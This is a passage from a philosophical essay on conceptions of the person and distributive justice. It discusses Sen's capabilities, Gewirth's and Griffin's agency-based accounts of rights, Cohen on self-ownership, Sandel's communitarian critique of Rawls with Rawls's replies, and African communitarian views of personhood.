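The equal division in the middle row is roughly what Rawls's measure supports, if the units stand for primary goods such as income. Equal division suits a view of persons as agents, because it gives each person the same means and leaves them to decide how to use them. But it gives B nothing extra for the disability. Sen sees an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's measure, since it identifies a person's advantage with goods and ignores what the goods do for the person. Rawls had warned that hard cases can distract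 people by arousing pity and anxiety. Sen replies that leaving disability out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He adds that the problem extends beyond hard cases, because needs also vary with climate, work, pregnancy and body size. A man with a parasitic disease, for example, may eat more than his poorer neighbour and still be more undernourished.

Equalizing satisfaction may not help B. If B is cheerful by temperament and gets twice as much satisfaction as A from each unit of functioning, an equal division of resources would already make their satisfaction equal, and B would have no claim to more, despite having half of A's functioning. Sen also argues that people who have been poor or oppressed for a long time often learn to want little, so satisfying their desires does not show that their lives are going well. By contrast, equalizing satisfaction would give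 more resources to people with expensive tastes, who might need champagne and caviar to be as satisfied as others are with a sandwich and beer.

Functioning therefore seems a better measure of B's interests than resources or satisfaction, but it does not settle the division. The rules in the top and bottom rows both use functioning, but one maximizes it and the other equalizes it. Sen acknowledges that one could add up his measure across people, as utilitarians do with utility. So even if a conception of the person determines what a legislature should measure, the legislature still needs a principle for distributing it.

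### Capability as a measure

Sen proposes comparing people by their capabilities, the functionings they are able to achieve. In 1979 he concentrated on basic ones, such as being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in the life of the community. In his well-known example, someone who fasts for religious reasons may be as badly nourished as a famine victim, but has the option of eating. A measure of capability distinguishes these two people, which a measure of functioning does not, and so takes some account of people's agency as well as their well-being.

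The measure also helps to explain why people in rich countries can be poor on incomes that would be high elsewhere. Sen takes an example from Adam Smith, who wrote about being able to appear in public without shame. The same capability requires more expensive clothes in a society where most people dress well.

It is difficult to combine different capabilities into one ranking. Suppose Carla scores 8 for nourishment and 4 for shelter, while Dan scores 6 and 5. Neither is better off in both respects, so the scores alone are not enough to rank them. Sen suggests agreeing on a range of weights instead of exact ones. If nourishment counts for half the total, Carla has 6 and Dan has 5.5, and giving nourishment more weight increases her lead. People who agree that nourishment matters at least as much as shelter can therefore agree that Carla is better off, even if they disagree about how much more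 it matters. When the range is too wide to settle which of two lives is better, Sen thinks it is acceptable to leave them unranked.

Someone still has to choose the weights. Sen distinguishes self-evaluation, which uses the person's judgment of what is valuable in their life, from standard-evaluation, which uses values that most people in the society accept. He thinks both are useful, but that a study of poverty in a community needs the shared standard. Self-evaluation gives more respect to people's agency. It also differs from asking people how satisfied they are. A woman who has come to terms with her disability may still judge that being able to walk would make her life better. A government would be acting paternalistically if it overrode her judgment, but not if it agreed with her.

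Some claims of justice are not claims to capability. Suppose two innocent defendants go free, one after a fair trial and the other because the judge tossed a coin. Both can then do all the same things, but the court has wronged the second. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen accepts that capability cannot account for rights to fair processes. He makes a similar point about equal pay in his 1979 lecture. A woman who does the same work as men can demand the same wage for that reason alone, even if her life is going no worse than theirs. He describes equality of basic capabilities as only a partial guide to what equality requires.

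### Gewirth's argument from agency to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth attempted something more ambitious, which was to derive rights from agency without first assuming that people are equal or have any moral standing. If he succeeded, everyone who acts would have to accept some principles of justice, including people who share none of Rawls's liberal ideals. His argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) consists of steps that each agent has to take for themselves:

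1. I act for purposes that I regard as worth achieving.
2. I cannot act successfully without freedom and well-being, so I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim rights to freedom and well-being.
4. I claim these rights because I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant that every other agent has them too.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains, the opening step involves no moral approval. A burglar regards breaking into a house as worth doing, by whatever standard he uses. Freedom means controlling one's behaviour by one's own informed and unforced choice. Well-being here means whatever people need to act successfully. Its basic level includes life, health, food and shelter. Another level covers what keeps people's abilities from diminishing, such as not being robbed or deceived. The last covers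 what increases them, such as education, income and self-esteem.

Gewirth bases his argument for rights on what any agent must believe to avoid self-contradiction, not directly on facts about what agents need. Strictly speaking, he concludes only that every rational agent must believe that all agents have these rights, not that they actually have them. He thinks this is enough for practical purposes, because people can do no better than act on what they are rationally required to believe.

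Critics have focused on the step from needing something to claiming a right to it. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2021) sets out this step as a proof by contradiction. If I deny that other people ought to leave my freedom and well-being alone, I accept that they may take these away, and therefore that I may go without them. This contradicts my earlier claim that I must have them.

The word "must" seems to change its meaning during this proof. If two castaways find a bottle of water that can keep only one of them alive, each must have the water in order to act at all, and neither can be indifferent to who gets it. Yet each could consistently think that the other does nothing wrong by reaching for the bottle. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre similarly objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that claiming a right to something differs from claiming to need it, because only a right implies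 that other people ought not to interfere.

Gewirthians reply that the rights in step 3 are only prudential, meaning that the agent claims them for the sake of her own interests and is not yet making a moral claim. Given those interests, a castaway cannot regard losing the water as acceptable. In answering three commentators, Gewirth repeated that agents contradict themselves if they deny having these rights, because they need freedom and well-being in order to act. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights* also defends him, on the ground that MacIntyre attacked a position Gewirth did not hold.

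The reply makes the step from my claim to yours harder to justify. If a prudential right is only a demand that serves my own interests, consistency requires me to admit that you have grounds for making the same demand on me, but it does not obviously give me a reason to comply. A chess player can see why her opponent wants to capture her queen, but she doesn't have to let him. Korsgaard has criticized Gewirth along these lines, arguing that he treats reasons as essentially private to the person who has them, though his defenders deny this.

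In a passage that Toddington quotes, Gewirth himself answers that the agent must claim her rights for the sufficient reason that she is a prospective agent. If being an agent is sufficient for having the rights, she cannot restrict them to herself. Nor can she claim them because of a special quality such as her intelligence, because she would then have to accept that she would lack them if she were less intelligent, even though she would need freedom and well-being just as much.

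This is a good answer to someone who claims rights only for people like themselves, but not to the castaway who claims no right at all and simply means to get the water. To answer her, step 3 would have to establish a right that gives other people duties, and her need for water does not seem to establish one. If step 3 establishes something weaker, consistency requires her only to grant that weaker thing to others. Beyleveld (1991), who classifies the published criticisms of Gewirth and tests them against his own reconstruction of the argument, contends that resistance to the argument comes from misunderstanding its method. That does not seem true of this objection, because one can accept the method and still question what an agent's needs commit her to.

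Gewirth's theory is still useful to someone who already believes that agents have equal standing, because it ranks the goods that agents can claim. When rights conflict, Gewirth gives priority to whatever people need most for successful action. So a passer-by must save a drowning child even if it ruins a good suit, and the state may tax wealthy people to pay for basic healthcare and education for the poor. Agents also have a right to help if they cannot secure freedom and well-being for themselves and others can help without giving up anything comparable. On this view, B has a strong claim to more than half of the 20 units if A can spare them.

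### Griffin's normative agency

James Griffin makes a more modest use of agency in *On Human Rights* (2008). He wants to make the idea of human rights more definite by arguing that they protect normative agency. He does not try to prove that anyone who denies human rights contradicts themselves. *Normative Agency and Cross-Cultural Human Rights in East Asia* (Corrigan and Cokelet 2024) describes normative agency as the human capacity to choose and pursue a conception of a worthwhile life.

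Griffin bases human rights on three values. People need autonomy to choose their own path without being controlled by others, liberty to follow it without being forcibly stopped, and a minimum provision of education, information and resources, without which their choices would not be real. *Griffin on Human Rights*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that this account produces a much shorter list of human rights than the ones in common use.

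Griffin's account gives B a claim, but a limited one. Suppose that living as an agent requires a functioning of at least 6. B then needs 12 of the 20 units, which leaves 8 for A. An equal division would leave B at 5, which is less than B is owed. But if the society had 60 units, it could give B the 12 units and A the 6 units they need, and Griffin's account would not determine how to divide the other 42.

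Griffin intends this limit. In a passage Eddy quotes, he says that human rights protect "that somewhat austere state, the life of an agent", rather than a good or happy life. He does not claim that agency is all that matters, or even that it matters most.

Agency may not explain all the human rights Griffin wants to keep. He argues that torture violates a human right because torturers typically try to break a person's will, for example to make them confess or betray a friend. Torturers often do try to do this, but suppose a guard hurts a prisoner for amusement, wants nothing from him, and leaves him as able to make decisions as before. The most obvious wrong here is the pain, and a bearer of interests can object to pain whether or not it affects their capacity to choose.

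Griffin's critics have asked why human rights should depend on this one feature of persons, and the legal philosopher Carl Wellman wonders why anyone should accept Griffin's account of personhood as their foundation. *Personhood versus Human Needs as Grounds for Human Rights* criticizes his view of agency as narrowly liberal and proposes instead to protect what people need for a minimally decent level of the activities found in every society. Tasioulas (2015) examines agency-based and needs-based accounts together, as two kinds of moderate foundationalism. In *Human Rights as Fundamental Conditions for a Good Life* (2014), S. Matthew Liao appeals to the conditions of a good life, so agency is only part of what matters. These alternatives deal better with the case of the bored guard, since freedom from severe pain is plausibly both a need and a condition of a good life. They also make it easier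 to include people who have interests but cannot act as agents, whom *The Languages of Rights and of Human Rights* (2010) accuses Griffin of leaving out.

### Persons as owners of themselves

Libertarians emphasize a different aspect of agency, control over one's own body and labour. Nozick's case for strong individual rights relies partly on the idea that people own themselves. G. A. Cohen (1995) explains in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* that, under this principle, each person belongs to himself and so owes no service or product to anyone else. Self-owners have the kind of rights over themselves that a slaveholder claims over a slave.

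If A had grown all 20 units on A's own land, a libertarian would let A keep them, and B would have nothing unless A chose to give some away. The utilitarian also gives A all 20, but for a different reason. If B had grown them, the libertarian would let B keep all 20, even though A could make twice as much use of them.

Cohen rejects the libertarian conclusion, but he does not think egalitarians should deny self-ownership simply because it conflicts with equality. In his 1986 essay on self-ownership, he points out that libertarians already know about the conflict, so the objection will not move them. He also thinks the appeal of self-ownership rivals that of egalitarian principles. For example, most people are horrified by the idea that the state might take an eye from someone with two and give it to someone with none, and self-ownership seems to explain why.

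Cohen later suggested another explanation. He imagined a world in which everyone is born without eyes and the state gives each baby an artificial pair, which it continues to own. If an adult lost both eyes, people might still object to a lottery that took one back from someone else to replace them. Since nobody owns their eyes in this world, the objection must rest on something other than ownership, perhaps a dislike of severe interference in people's lives. Someone can share that dislike and still think the state may tax earnings.

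Cohen's main argument concerns the land and materials that people need, besides their own labour, to produce anything. The fact that people own themselves does not settle who owns these. Libertarians usually assume that land belongs to nobody until somebody takes it. Cohen considers the alternative that everyone owns it jointly, so that each person may veto its use. Suppose that A could grow 20 units, B can grow nothing, and both will starve if they fail to agree. A cannot farm without B's permission, and B cannot eat without A's work. Their bargaining positions are equal, so they might well agree on 10 each. A keeps self-ownership but gets no larger share for being more productive.

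A libertarian will probably object that A's self-ownership is worthless if A cannot even dig a hole without B's consent. Cohen answers that a worker without property in Nozick's society is in much the same position, since he may own himself but must persuade some owner to employ him or go hungry. The abstract of Cohen (1986), *Self-ownership, world-ownership, and equality*, uses the example of the "most abject proletarian". If he counts as a self-owner, then so do A and B, and a society of self-owners can be equal. If he does not, then self-ownership worth having requires some access to resources, which Nozick's principles do not guarantee. Cohen admits that egalitarians who rely on joint ownership have the same trouble providing real freedom.

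The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack has tried to fill the gap with a proviso that people may not use their property in ways that prevent others from using their own powers. Palomino Flores (2020) argues that the proviso does not answer Cohen's criticism, because a system of collective property could also comply with it.

Cohen's argument seems to defeat the claim that self-ownership by itself justifies large inequalities, but it leaves open whether people own themselves. A libertarian can still defend private ownership of land on other grounds, such as the work people put into improving it or the wealth that markets produce, but that defense relies on more than a conception of the person. Gewirth and Nozick both start from persons as agents but disagree about whether the state may tax the rich to help the poor. Gewirth considers everything people need to act successfully, while Nozick considers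 mainly whether anyone has forced them to do something or taken what is theirs.

### Including both in one conception

Theories that start from agency tend to count people's interests only when they affect action. Gewirth can object to an illness that stops someone from working, but he has a less direct explanation of why an hour of severe pain matters if the sufferer can act just as well afterwards. Defining a person's well-being as the achievement of their aims is no better. Winning the campaign to clean up the river would then have been good for the campaigner whatever else she lost, and it would be very hard to say that she had sacrificed anything.

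Sen keeps both aspects without reducing either to the other. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* explains that he also distinguishes achieving something from being free to achieve it. One can therefore compare people's well-being, their success as agents, their freedom to achieve well-being, or their freedom to achieve their aims more generally. This helps with the campaigner, whose well-being is now low but who was free to live comfortably for most of those ten years and chose not to. If justice concerns people's freedom to achieve well-being, she has no claim to full compensation for the life she gave up. She may still have some claim to help because she is not free to live comfortably now, so it again matters whether the legislature looks at her whole life or at her present needs.

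Cohen suspects that Sen, in making this combination, gives too much importance to agency. In *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods, and Capabilities*, he points out that goods can benefit people who do nothing with them, as when food nourishes a baby. As Pettit (2001) reports, he also accuses Sen there of having an "athletic" image of the person, on which people live well only if they bring about the good things in their lives by their own choice and effort. Cohen himself proposes equality of access to advantage, the view that people should have equal access to a range of benefits that includes more than capabilities.

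Pettit agrees that the criticism would be damaging if accurate, but he defends Sen. Sen can say that draining a malarial swamp makes the people nearby freer to live as they would choose, even though they did none of the draining. That seems right for adults who would choose to be healthy. But it is rather strained to say that food makes a baby freer to live as it would choose, and it seems simpler to say that the baby has an interest in being fed.

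The cases of the monument and the disability suggest a more definite way to combine the two aspects. People's interests could determine how much they can claim from others, and their agency could determine what they may do with it. The man who wants to build the monument would have a claim to enough money for food, but he would be free to spend it on stone. B would receive 13.3 units because of the disability, but could spend some of them on singing lessons rather than a better wheelchair, and A could not complain that B was wasting them.

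This arrangement works less well if B spends everything on singing lessons and then asks for help with getting about. Helping again would let B's choices increase the cost to A, while refusing would leave B housebound for the sake of treating B as a responsible agent. Knowing that persons have interests and are also agents does not settle what the society should do, because that depends on how far it ought to hold people to their choices. The legislators disagreed about the same question in the case of the well-paid clerk who had saved nothing.

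## The self and its attachments: the communitarian objection

It makes sense to hold people to their choices only where they had a choice, and nobody chooses their parents or their first language. Many people also feel bound by a faith or a country they were born into. In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), the American philosopher Michael Sandel argued that Rawls could not account for such attachments, because his theory depended on a false picture of the person.

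Philosophers usually call this the communitarian objection and associate it with Sandel, MacIntyre, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer. In a review of Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism* (1993), Sandel (1994) calls the label misleading because it suggests that rights should rest on whatever values prevail in a community. He asks instead whether anyone can justify rights without relying on some view of the good life.

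### A self that exists before its aims

Sandel's target is the claim that the right is prior to the good, which has two meanings. It can mean that individual rights outweigh the general welfare. It can also mean that the justification of those rights does not depend on any particular view of the good life. Someone who thinks the state must never ban worship, because worship is among the greatest human goods, accepts the claim about weight and rejects the one about justification. Sandel mainly disputes the claim about justification, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

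1. Justice comes before every other virtue of social institutions, and its principles do not presuppose any particular view of the good.
2. This is possible only if persons exist before, and independently of, their aims and attachments.
3. Such a person could lose any aim or attachment and still be who they are.
4. Real people partly consist of attachments they did not choose.
5. The theory therefore misdescribes the people whose institutions it is supposed to govern.

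The first premise is from Rawls, who opens and closes *A Theory of Justice* with it, as Sandel points out in the chapter *Justice and the Moral Subject*. Rawls compares justice with truth, saying that people should reject an elegant theory if it is false and abolish an efficient institution if it is unjust.

Sandel explains the second premise most fully in a 1984 essay, "The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self", reprinted in Farrelly's reader *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). He begins with Kant, who argued that people want different things and disagree even about what happiness is, so principles based on anyone's aims would impose those aims on others. Kant based morality instead on the subject who has the aims and can choose freely among them. Rawls found this subject too obscure because it stands outside the world of experience. On Sandel's reading, Rawls used the original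 position to reach the same conclusion by more ordinary means, but he still needed a self that comes before its aims. Sandel can cite Rawls's remark in *A Theory of Justice* that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it".

Sandel calls this the unencumbered self. It always keeps some distance between "the values I have and the person I am". It can join a choir or a trade union and value the other members' company, but it cannot belong to any group whose claims on it came before its choice to join. Sandel thinks most people do belong to such groups. They understand themselves as members of a particular family, people or nation, and they may owe these groups "more than justice requires or even permits". He thinks a person incapable of such attachments would have no character or moral depth.

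In *Democracy's Discontent* (1996), Sandel gives the example of Robert E. Lee, who opposed secession but fought for the Confederacy because he could not bring himself to take up arms against Virginia. The example shows how strong an unchosen loyalty can be, and also why one might want justice to come first, since Lee's loyalty led him to fight for a slave state.

The fourth premise is plausible as psychology, but it is not obviously about the metaphysics of persons. Matolino, in *Defending Rawls on the Self*, compares Sandel with Parfit and Williams, who ask what makes someone the same person over time, and concludes that Sandel is discussing something else. That seems right, since a monk who cannot imagine himself outside his monastery would survive its closure on any of the usual accounts of personal identity. But Sandel's objection could still succeed on this reading, because Rawls might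 have misdescribed how people understand themselves or what they owe one another.

The second premise is weaker. Suppose two congregations share a building, and the members of each regard their faith as part of who they are. They have good reason to agree on a timetable that does not presuppose that either faith is true, and deeper attachment, if anything, strengthens that reason. So people can want principles that are neutral between views of the good because they disagree, rather than because they see themselves as detached from their aims. In 1994, Sandel acknowledged that Rawls had adopted a justification of this kind. The second premise may well describe how Rawls argued in 1971, but that does not show that every defender of the priority of the right has to argue that way.

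### Talents as a common asset

Sandel's other argument concerns the difference principle. In the chapter *Possession, Desert, and Distributive Justice*, he argues that Rawls's theories of the person and of justice do not fit together.

The surgeon and the porters from the dispute with Nozick illustrate the argument. Rawls thinks the surgeon did nothing to deserve her steady hands and may profit from them only on terms that also benefit less lucky people. Sandel thinks this treats her as an unencumbered self: her talents are things she has, not part of who she is, so they cannot make her deserve anything. But even if she does not deserve what her talents earn, it does not follow that her society does. It is as much an accident that the talents turned up in her country as that they turned up in her.

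Sandel thinks that a principle of sharing must presuppose some moral tie between the people who share. If the surgeon and the porters belonged to a community that was part of who each of them was, taxing her for their benefit would not use her for the sake of strangers. The unencumbered self cannot belong to such a community, so the difference principle seems open to Rawls's own complaint about utilitarianism, that it sacrifices some people to benefit others. Nozick concludes that the state should not redistribute, but Sandel concludes that redistribution needs a stronger idea of community than Rawls can allow.

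Part of this argument does not apply to Rawls, because he can deny that people deserve their talents without treating talents as detachable from the person. Even if the surgeon would be somebody else without her dexterity and patience, she did nothing to deserve being the person she is. In his 2001 restatement, Rawls also says that the common asset is the distribution of talents, meaning that people are good at different things and can all gain from this. The talents themselves belong to the people who have them.

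Rawls can also point to a tie that does not involve anyone's identity. The surgeon cannot operate unless somebody wheels in the patients and cleans the theatre, and her neighbours paid for much of her training. She can therefore owe these people fair terms even if she feels no more kinship with them than with people in Peru.

Rawls has a harder time saying who belongs to the group that shares. The surgeon's instruments may come from Sialkot in Pakistan, whose workshops supply hospitals all over the world. If cooperation creates the tie between those who share, the people who make the scalpels seem to have a claim too, but Rawls assumes a self-contained society and leaves them out. Sandel is right that the difference principle needs some way of identifying those who share. A common national identity would exclude the instrument makers, but we would need a further argument to show that excluding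 them is fair.

### The Monopoly reply

Rawls answered Sandel briefly in 1985. He calls the original position a "device of representation", meaning that each of its features stands for something people already believe about fair agreement. The representatives in it do not know their religion, but it does not follow that people are essentially beings without one.

Rawls says that arguing within the limits of the original position no more commits someone to a view of the self than playing Monopoly commits them to believing that they are a landlord in a ruthless contest. He says it is an illusion that the veil of ignorance has metaphysical implications.

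This is a good answer to anyone who infers the nature of persons from the description of the representatives. *Reassessing the Self* (2025) defends Rawls in the same way, arguing that Sandel confuses Rawls's account of moral personhood with the hypothetical situation in which the representatives choose. But Sandel also relied on passages near the end of *A Theory of Justice* in which Rawls discusses actual persons and their nature, and the comparison with Monopoly does not explain those passages. Rawls doubts that the passages require Sandel's interpretation, and adds that the essential point is whether one can understand justice as fairness without it.

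Rawls thinks the choice behind the veil shows which institutions are just, whereas nobody thinks the rules of Monopoly settle what a real tenant owes a real landlord. He therefore needs to explain why people should reason behind the veil about something that matters so much to them. In his review, Sandel asks why, if the rules of the original position no longer express a nature people have independently of their aims, they should set aside their deepest convictions when they think about justice.

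### Saul, Paul and the devout citizen

Rawls's answer depends on distinguishing a person's public identity, their legal standing as a citizen, from their nonpublic identity, the convictions and attachments that shape their life. He accepts much of what Sandel says about nonpublic identity. People may find it "simply unthinkable" to view themselves apart from their faith or their loyalties, and might see no point in carrying on without them. Rawls denies only that the law should treat such attachments as part of what makes someone a citizen.

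Rawls's example is Saul of Tarsus, who persecuted the early Christians until his conversion on the road to Damascus and became Paul the Apostle. Saul's friends might well have said that he was no longer the same person, and in the nonpublic sense they would have been right. But if Saul had borrowed money for the journey, Paul would still have owed it. He also remained the same person in the sense that concerns most philosophers of mind, since he had the same body and remembered being Saul. Rawls admits in a note that this sense is less distinct from the nonpublic one for those who, like Parfit, count continuity of aims as part of personal identity.

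In the biblical story, Saul was travelling to Damascus to arrest people for their beliefs, so in his world people could lose their liberty by converting. Rawls recognizes that many societies have made basic rights depend on religion, and he says they have a different political conception of the person. The distinction between public and nonpublic identity is therefore normative. It is about how citizens of a democracy should treat converts, so no fact about Saul's psychology could refute it.

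To keep these identities apart, a devout citizen has to accept that people who leave her faith keep their rights, and she has to refrain from basing the principles of justice on that faith. But Rawls does not expect her to live as two unconnected people. *As concepções de pessoa na teoria da justiça de John Rawls* (Sobreira and Carmo, 2023) quotes a passage from *Political Liberalism* in which he says that citizens have to adjust and reconcile their political and other commitments.

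Many believers manage this without much difficulty. A Catholic judge may grant divorces under a law that her church condemns. Her faith may even give her a reason to support toleration and keep her religion out of the law, if she believes that God does not value forced worship.

Sandel objects that the separation turns religious duties into mere preferences, because it gives citizens' claims the same weight whether they express a commandment or a whim. This seems unfair to Rawls, whose argument for liberty of conscience depends on people being unable to trade religious convictions as they trade ordinary preferences.

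Sandel's examples of conflict are more troubling. If the Catholic Church is right about when human life begins, he says, abortion was killing about one and a half million people a year in the United States. A citizen who believes this cannot easily agree to set the question aside for the sake of cooperation, any more than she could for other killings. Sandel defends a right to abortion because he thinks ending an early pregnancy differs morally from killing a child. But he thinks defenders of the right have to argue for that difference rather than remain neutral about it.

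Sandel compares political liberals to Stephen Douglas, who argued in his 1858 debates with Abraham Lincoln that the federal government should take no position on slavery and let each territory decide. Lincoln replied that only people who saw nothing wrong in slavery could be indifferent to the outcome. Rawls is not indifferent, since his conception of citizens as free and equal rules out slavery. But he draws that conception from the public culture of a democracy, and in 1858 the American Constitution required the return of fugitive slaves. Sandel adds that the abolitionists usually argued in religious terms, so a devout abolitionist who kept her faith out of politics would have had to give up her best-known arguments. Rawls makes an exception for the abolitionists in *Political Liberalism* because, he argues, their appeals to religion helped bring about a society with secure political values.

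How much a citizen can leave out of politics seems to depend more on what she believes than on whether her beliefs are part of her identity. Consider an atheist who decides at thirty, after reading some philosophy, that factory farming is an atrocity. She can easily imagine having gone on eating meat, and she may change her mind again. She will still find it hard to set her conviction aside when others propose to leave the matter to each consumer, because she believes, like the Catholic, that somebody else is suffering a grave wrong.

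### What follows from a view of the self

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor offers a way to test whether Sandel's view of the self has political consequences. In "Cross-Purposes" (1989), he distinguishes ontological questions, about what explains social life, from questions of advocacy, about what to support, such as more individual liberty or a stronger common life. On the ontological questions, atomists explain social life by the properties of individuals, while holists think that individuals themselves cannot be understood apart from their society.

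Charles Taylor points out that people have held all four combinations of atomism or holism with support for individual liberty or collective life. Nozick is an atomist who supports individual liberty, and Marx a holist who supports collective life. Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian liberal, thought that people could develop only in society but still wanted strict limits on the state. The psychologist B. F. Skinner started from individuals and their conditioning but proposed a thoroughly planned community.

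Sandel's fourth premise therefore does not by itself support any particular politics. Suppose two legislators agree that a girl raised in a strict religious community partly consists of her attachment to it. One wants the state to protect the community because she would lose part of herself without it. The other wants the state to inspect the community's schools because leaders with so much power over what children become can do them great harm.

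Sandel's hopes for a politics with more moral substance raise a similar difficulty. In Noema's *The Vulnerability Of The Liberal Neutral State* (2026), an interviewer asks whether MAGA, Donald Trump's political movement, has done what he recommended. Sandel agrees that it has appealed very effectively to people's sense that their communities are falling apart, but describes its message as "a kind of hyper-nationalism". He needs something besides the encumbered self to explain why people should prefer his idea of community to that one.

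Charles Taylor thinks the two kinds of question are related, because a view of the self can show that a proposal is unworkable or has drawbacks its supporters have overlooked. He reads Sandel's argument about the difference principle as suggesting that people may keep paying for extensive redistribution only if they feel strongly that they belong together. This is a claim about stability, which Rawls wanted to check after the representatives had chosen their principles. It is more modest than Sandel's claim that the theory is incoherent, and evidence about actual welfare states could support or undermine it.

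Will Kymlicka argues in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) that liberals need to claim only that people can re-examine any particular aim and may come to reject it, not that the self exists without aims. People re-examine an aim while keeping other attachments. A young man from a family of soldiers might begin to doubt the army because of the honesty his father taught him. He would then compare a soldier's life with, say, a teacher's, each of which has many attachments of its own.

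Sandel's 1984 essay allows for this, since he writes that people can reflect on their history and gain some distance from it, although the distance is "always precarious and provisional". Kymlicka can agree, because even a precarious distance gives people an interest in being able to change how they live. Once Sandel admits that people can revise even the attachments that help to make them who they are, little seems to remain of his objection to rights that protect their ability to do so. He could still object that liberal societies encourage too much of this reflection, but that would be a claim about the good life and not about the structure of the self.

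Kymlicka's reply also causes some trouble for Rawls. In "Two Models of Pluralism and Tolerance" (1992), he asks why people who regard their religious aims as fixed in private life should accept a public conception on which they can revise them. Such people might prefer something like the Ottoman millet system, which tolerated Jewish and Christian communities and let them largely govern themselves, but gave little protection to members who questioned their own leaders. Rawls's liberty to leave a church goes well beyond such toleration. It seems to require the belief that being able to revise one's aims is valuable, even for people who expect never to do it. That belief is a normative conception of the person, though a much weaker one than the view that the self exists before its aims.

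### Persons and community in African philosophy

A parallel debate began in African philosophy at about the same time, with an even stronger claim about what the community contributes. In "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984), the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that a human being becomes a person after birth, through initiation into a community and by meeting its obligations, and that people can do this more or less well, or fail. He cites an Igbo proverb that an old man sitting down can see what a young man cannot see standing up, and applies it to the growth of wisdom and the other excellences he thinks full personhood requires.

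Menkiti uses "person" for a moral status that people achieve, so he is not answering Parfit's question about survival. Sandel thinks that attachments help make people who they are, while Menkiti thinks that a community helps make them persons at all. Menkiti sees Rawls as closer to his view than most Western philosophers are, because Rawls gives moral capacities a central place. But Rawls requires only the capacity for a sense of justice, and Menkiti emphasizes what people do with that capacity.

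Menkiti concludes that duties to the community come first and individual rights are secondary. This conclusion does not follow from the claim that communities form persons, since a community might form people precisely by respecting their rights. It follows more easily if rights belong to persons and people become persons by doing their duty. But a serious difficulty with this view is that a young adult who has done little for anyone, or a habitual wrongdoer, would seem to have weaker rights than a respected elder.

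The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye defends a moderate communitarianism in "Person and Community in African Thought" (1992) and *Tradition and Modernity* (1997). He agrees that people are social by nature, and cites an Akan proverb that a person who descends from heaven descends into a human society. But he thinks the community only partly constitutes a person. People also have reason, a moral sense and a capacity to choose, which let them criticize the values they grew up with and sometimes reject them.

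Gyekye thinks Menkiti confuses being a person with being an admirable one. Akan speakers may say that a cruel man is "not a person", but they are condemning his conduct. He keeps his rights and still matters morally. People acquire a character and a social position over time, but they must already be persons to acquire them.

Gyekye therefore recognizes individual rights, which he bases on capacities that people have regardless of how their community sees them, but he does not give these rights the priority that Rawls gives the basic liberties. He thinks people also have strong duties to one another that they never agreed to, and that a community may sometimes override a right for an important common good.

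Suppose a village needs every adult to work two days a week on a dam, and a young man refuses because he wants to practise music. On Menkiti's view, his refusal counts against his standing as a person, and his claim to be left alone is weak from the start. Gyekye would say that he has a right to direct his own life, but that the village may override it if the harvest depends on the dam. In "Radicals versus Moderates" (2009), Bernard Matolino argues that Gyekye's position is not really distinct from the radical one he rejects. But even if the village makes the young man work on either view, the right Gyekye gives him puts the burden of justification on the village. It has to show that it needs the dam badly enough to interfere with him, which it could not do if the reservoir were only for a new fishing club.

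## Whether justice can do without a metaphysics of persons

Sandel, Menkiti and Gyekye each use an account of what persons are to support claims about justice. Rawls thinks political philosophers can do without a metaphysical account of persons, and he gave two arguments for this. In 1975 he argued that theories of personal identity do not show which moral conception is best. In 1985 he argued that citizens will never agree on such theories, so a public view of justice should not depend on one.

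Either argument could succeed without the other. If a philosopher proved that reductionism is true and that it supports utilitarianism, the 1975 argument would be wrong, but the 1985 argument would still apply as long as many reasonable citizens doubted the proof. If instead everyone came to accept the same theory of personal identity, disagreement would no longer be a reason to avoid the theory, but the 1975 argument could still hold because the theory might have no implications for how people should share anything.

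### The independence of moral theory

In *The Independence of Moral Theory* (1975), Rawls holds that philosophers can make progress in moral theory without first settling questions in other parts of philosophy. He uses "moral theory" to mean the study and comparison of substantive moral conceptions, such as utilitarianism, perfectionism (the view that institutions should promote human excellence) and his own view. Parfit had recently challenged the independence of moral theory by arguing that changing one's view of personal identity makes utilitarianism more plausible.

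Leite and Carvalho (2023), in *A objeção do self parfitiano na guinada política de John Rawls*, reconstruct Rawls's reply, which is that philosophers of mind may set conditions every criterion of personal identity has to meet, but each moral conception can use the criterion that suits it within those limits. A conception's ideal of the person explains why it gives more or less weight to continuity. Suppose a woman of sixty is deciding whether to keep a promise she made at thirty to look after her brother. A utilitarian mainly needs to know how much good keeping it would do. A Kantian, who thinks the woman is bound by her own word, also needs to know that she is the person who gave it.

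Rawls accepts that a Kantian view needs a stronger criterion of identity than utilitarianism does, because people can realize its ideal of the person only over a long time. He denies that this favours utilitarianism, since he thinks no degree of connectedness is natural or fixed. In one town, people might train for a trade for seven years, hold long leases and save for old age. In another, they might work and rent by the week and never plan beyond the summer. Lives in the first town would probably be more connected, partly because of its institutions. If a society based on Kantian principles is feasible, its members will come to live the connected lives it requires, and it doesn't matter that a utilitarian society could work with less connectedness.

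Rawls's reply addresses Parfit's claim that mental connections can be short-lived but, as Scheffler complained in *Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person*, overlooks his claim about depth. Everyone in the first town might remember their childhood vividly and carry out at sixty the plans they made at twenty. A reductionist would still say that their identity consists only in such connections, and no institution could add a further fact.

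Scheffler seems right about the reply, but the independence thesis can still be defended against his complaint. Parfit's conclusion about justice also depends on his assumption that a less deep fact is less important. That is a claim about value, and some reductionists reject it. A theory of identity therefore supports utilitarianism only for people who hold certain views about what matters. This is a weaker independence than Rawls wanted, because someone who holds those views would have good reason to change their mind about justice after reading Parfit.

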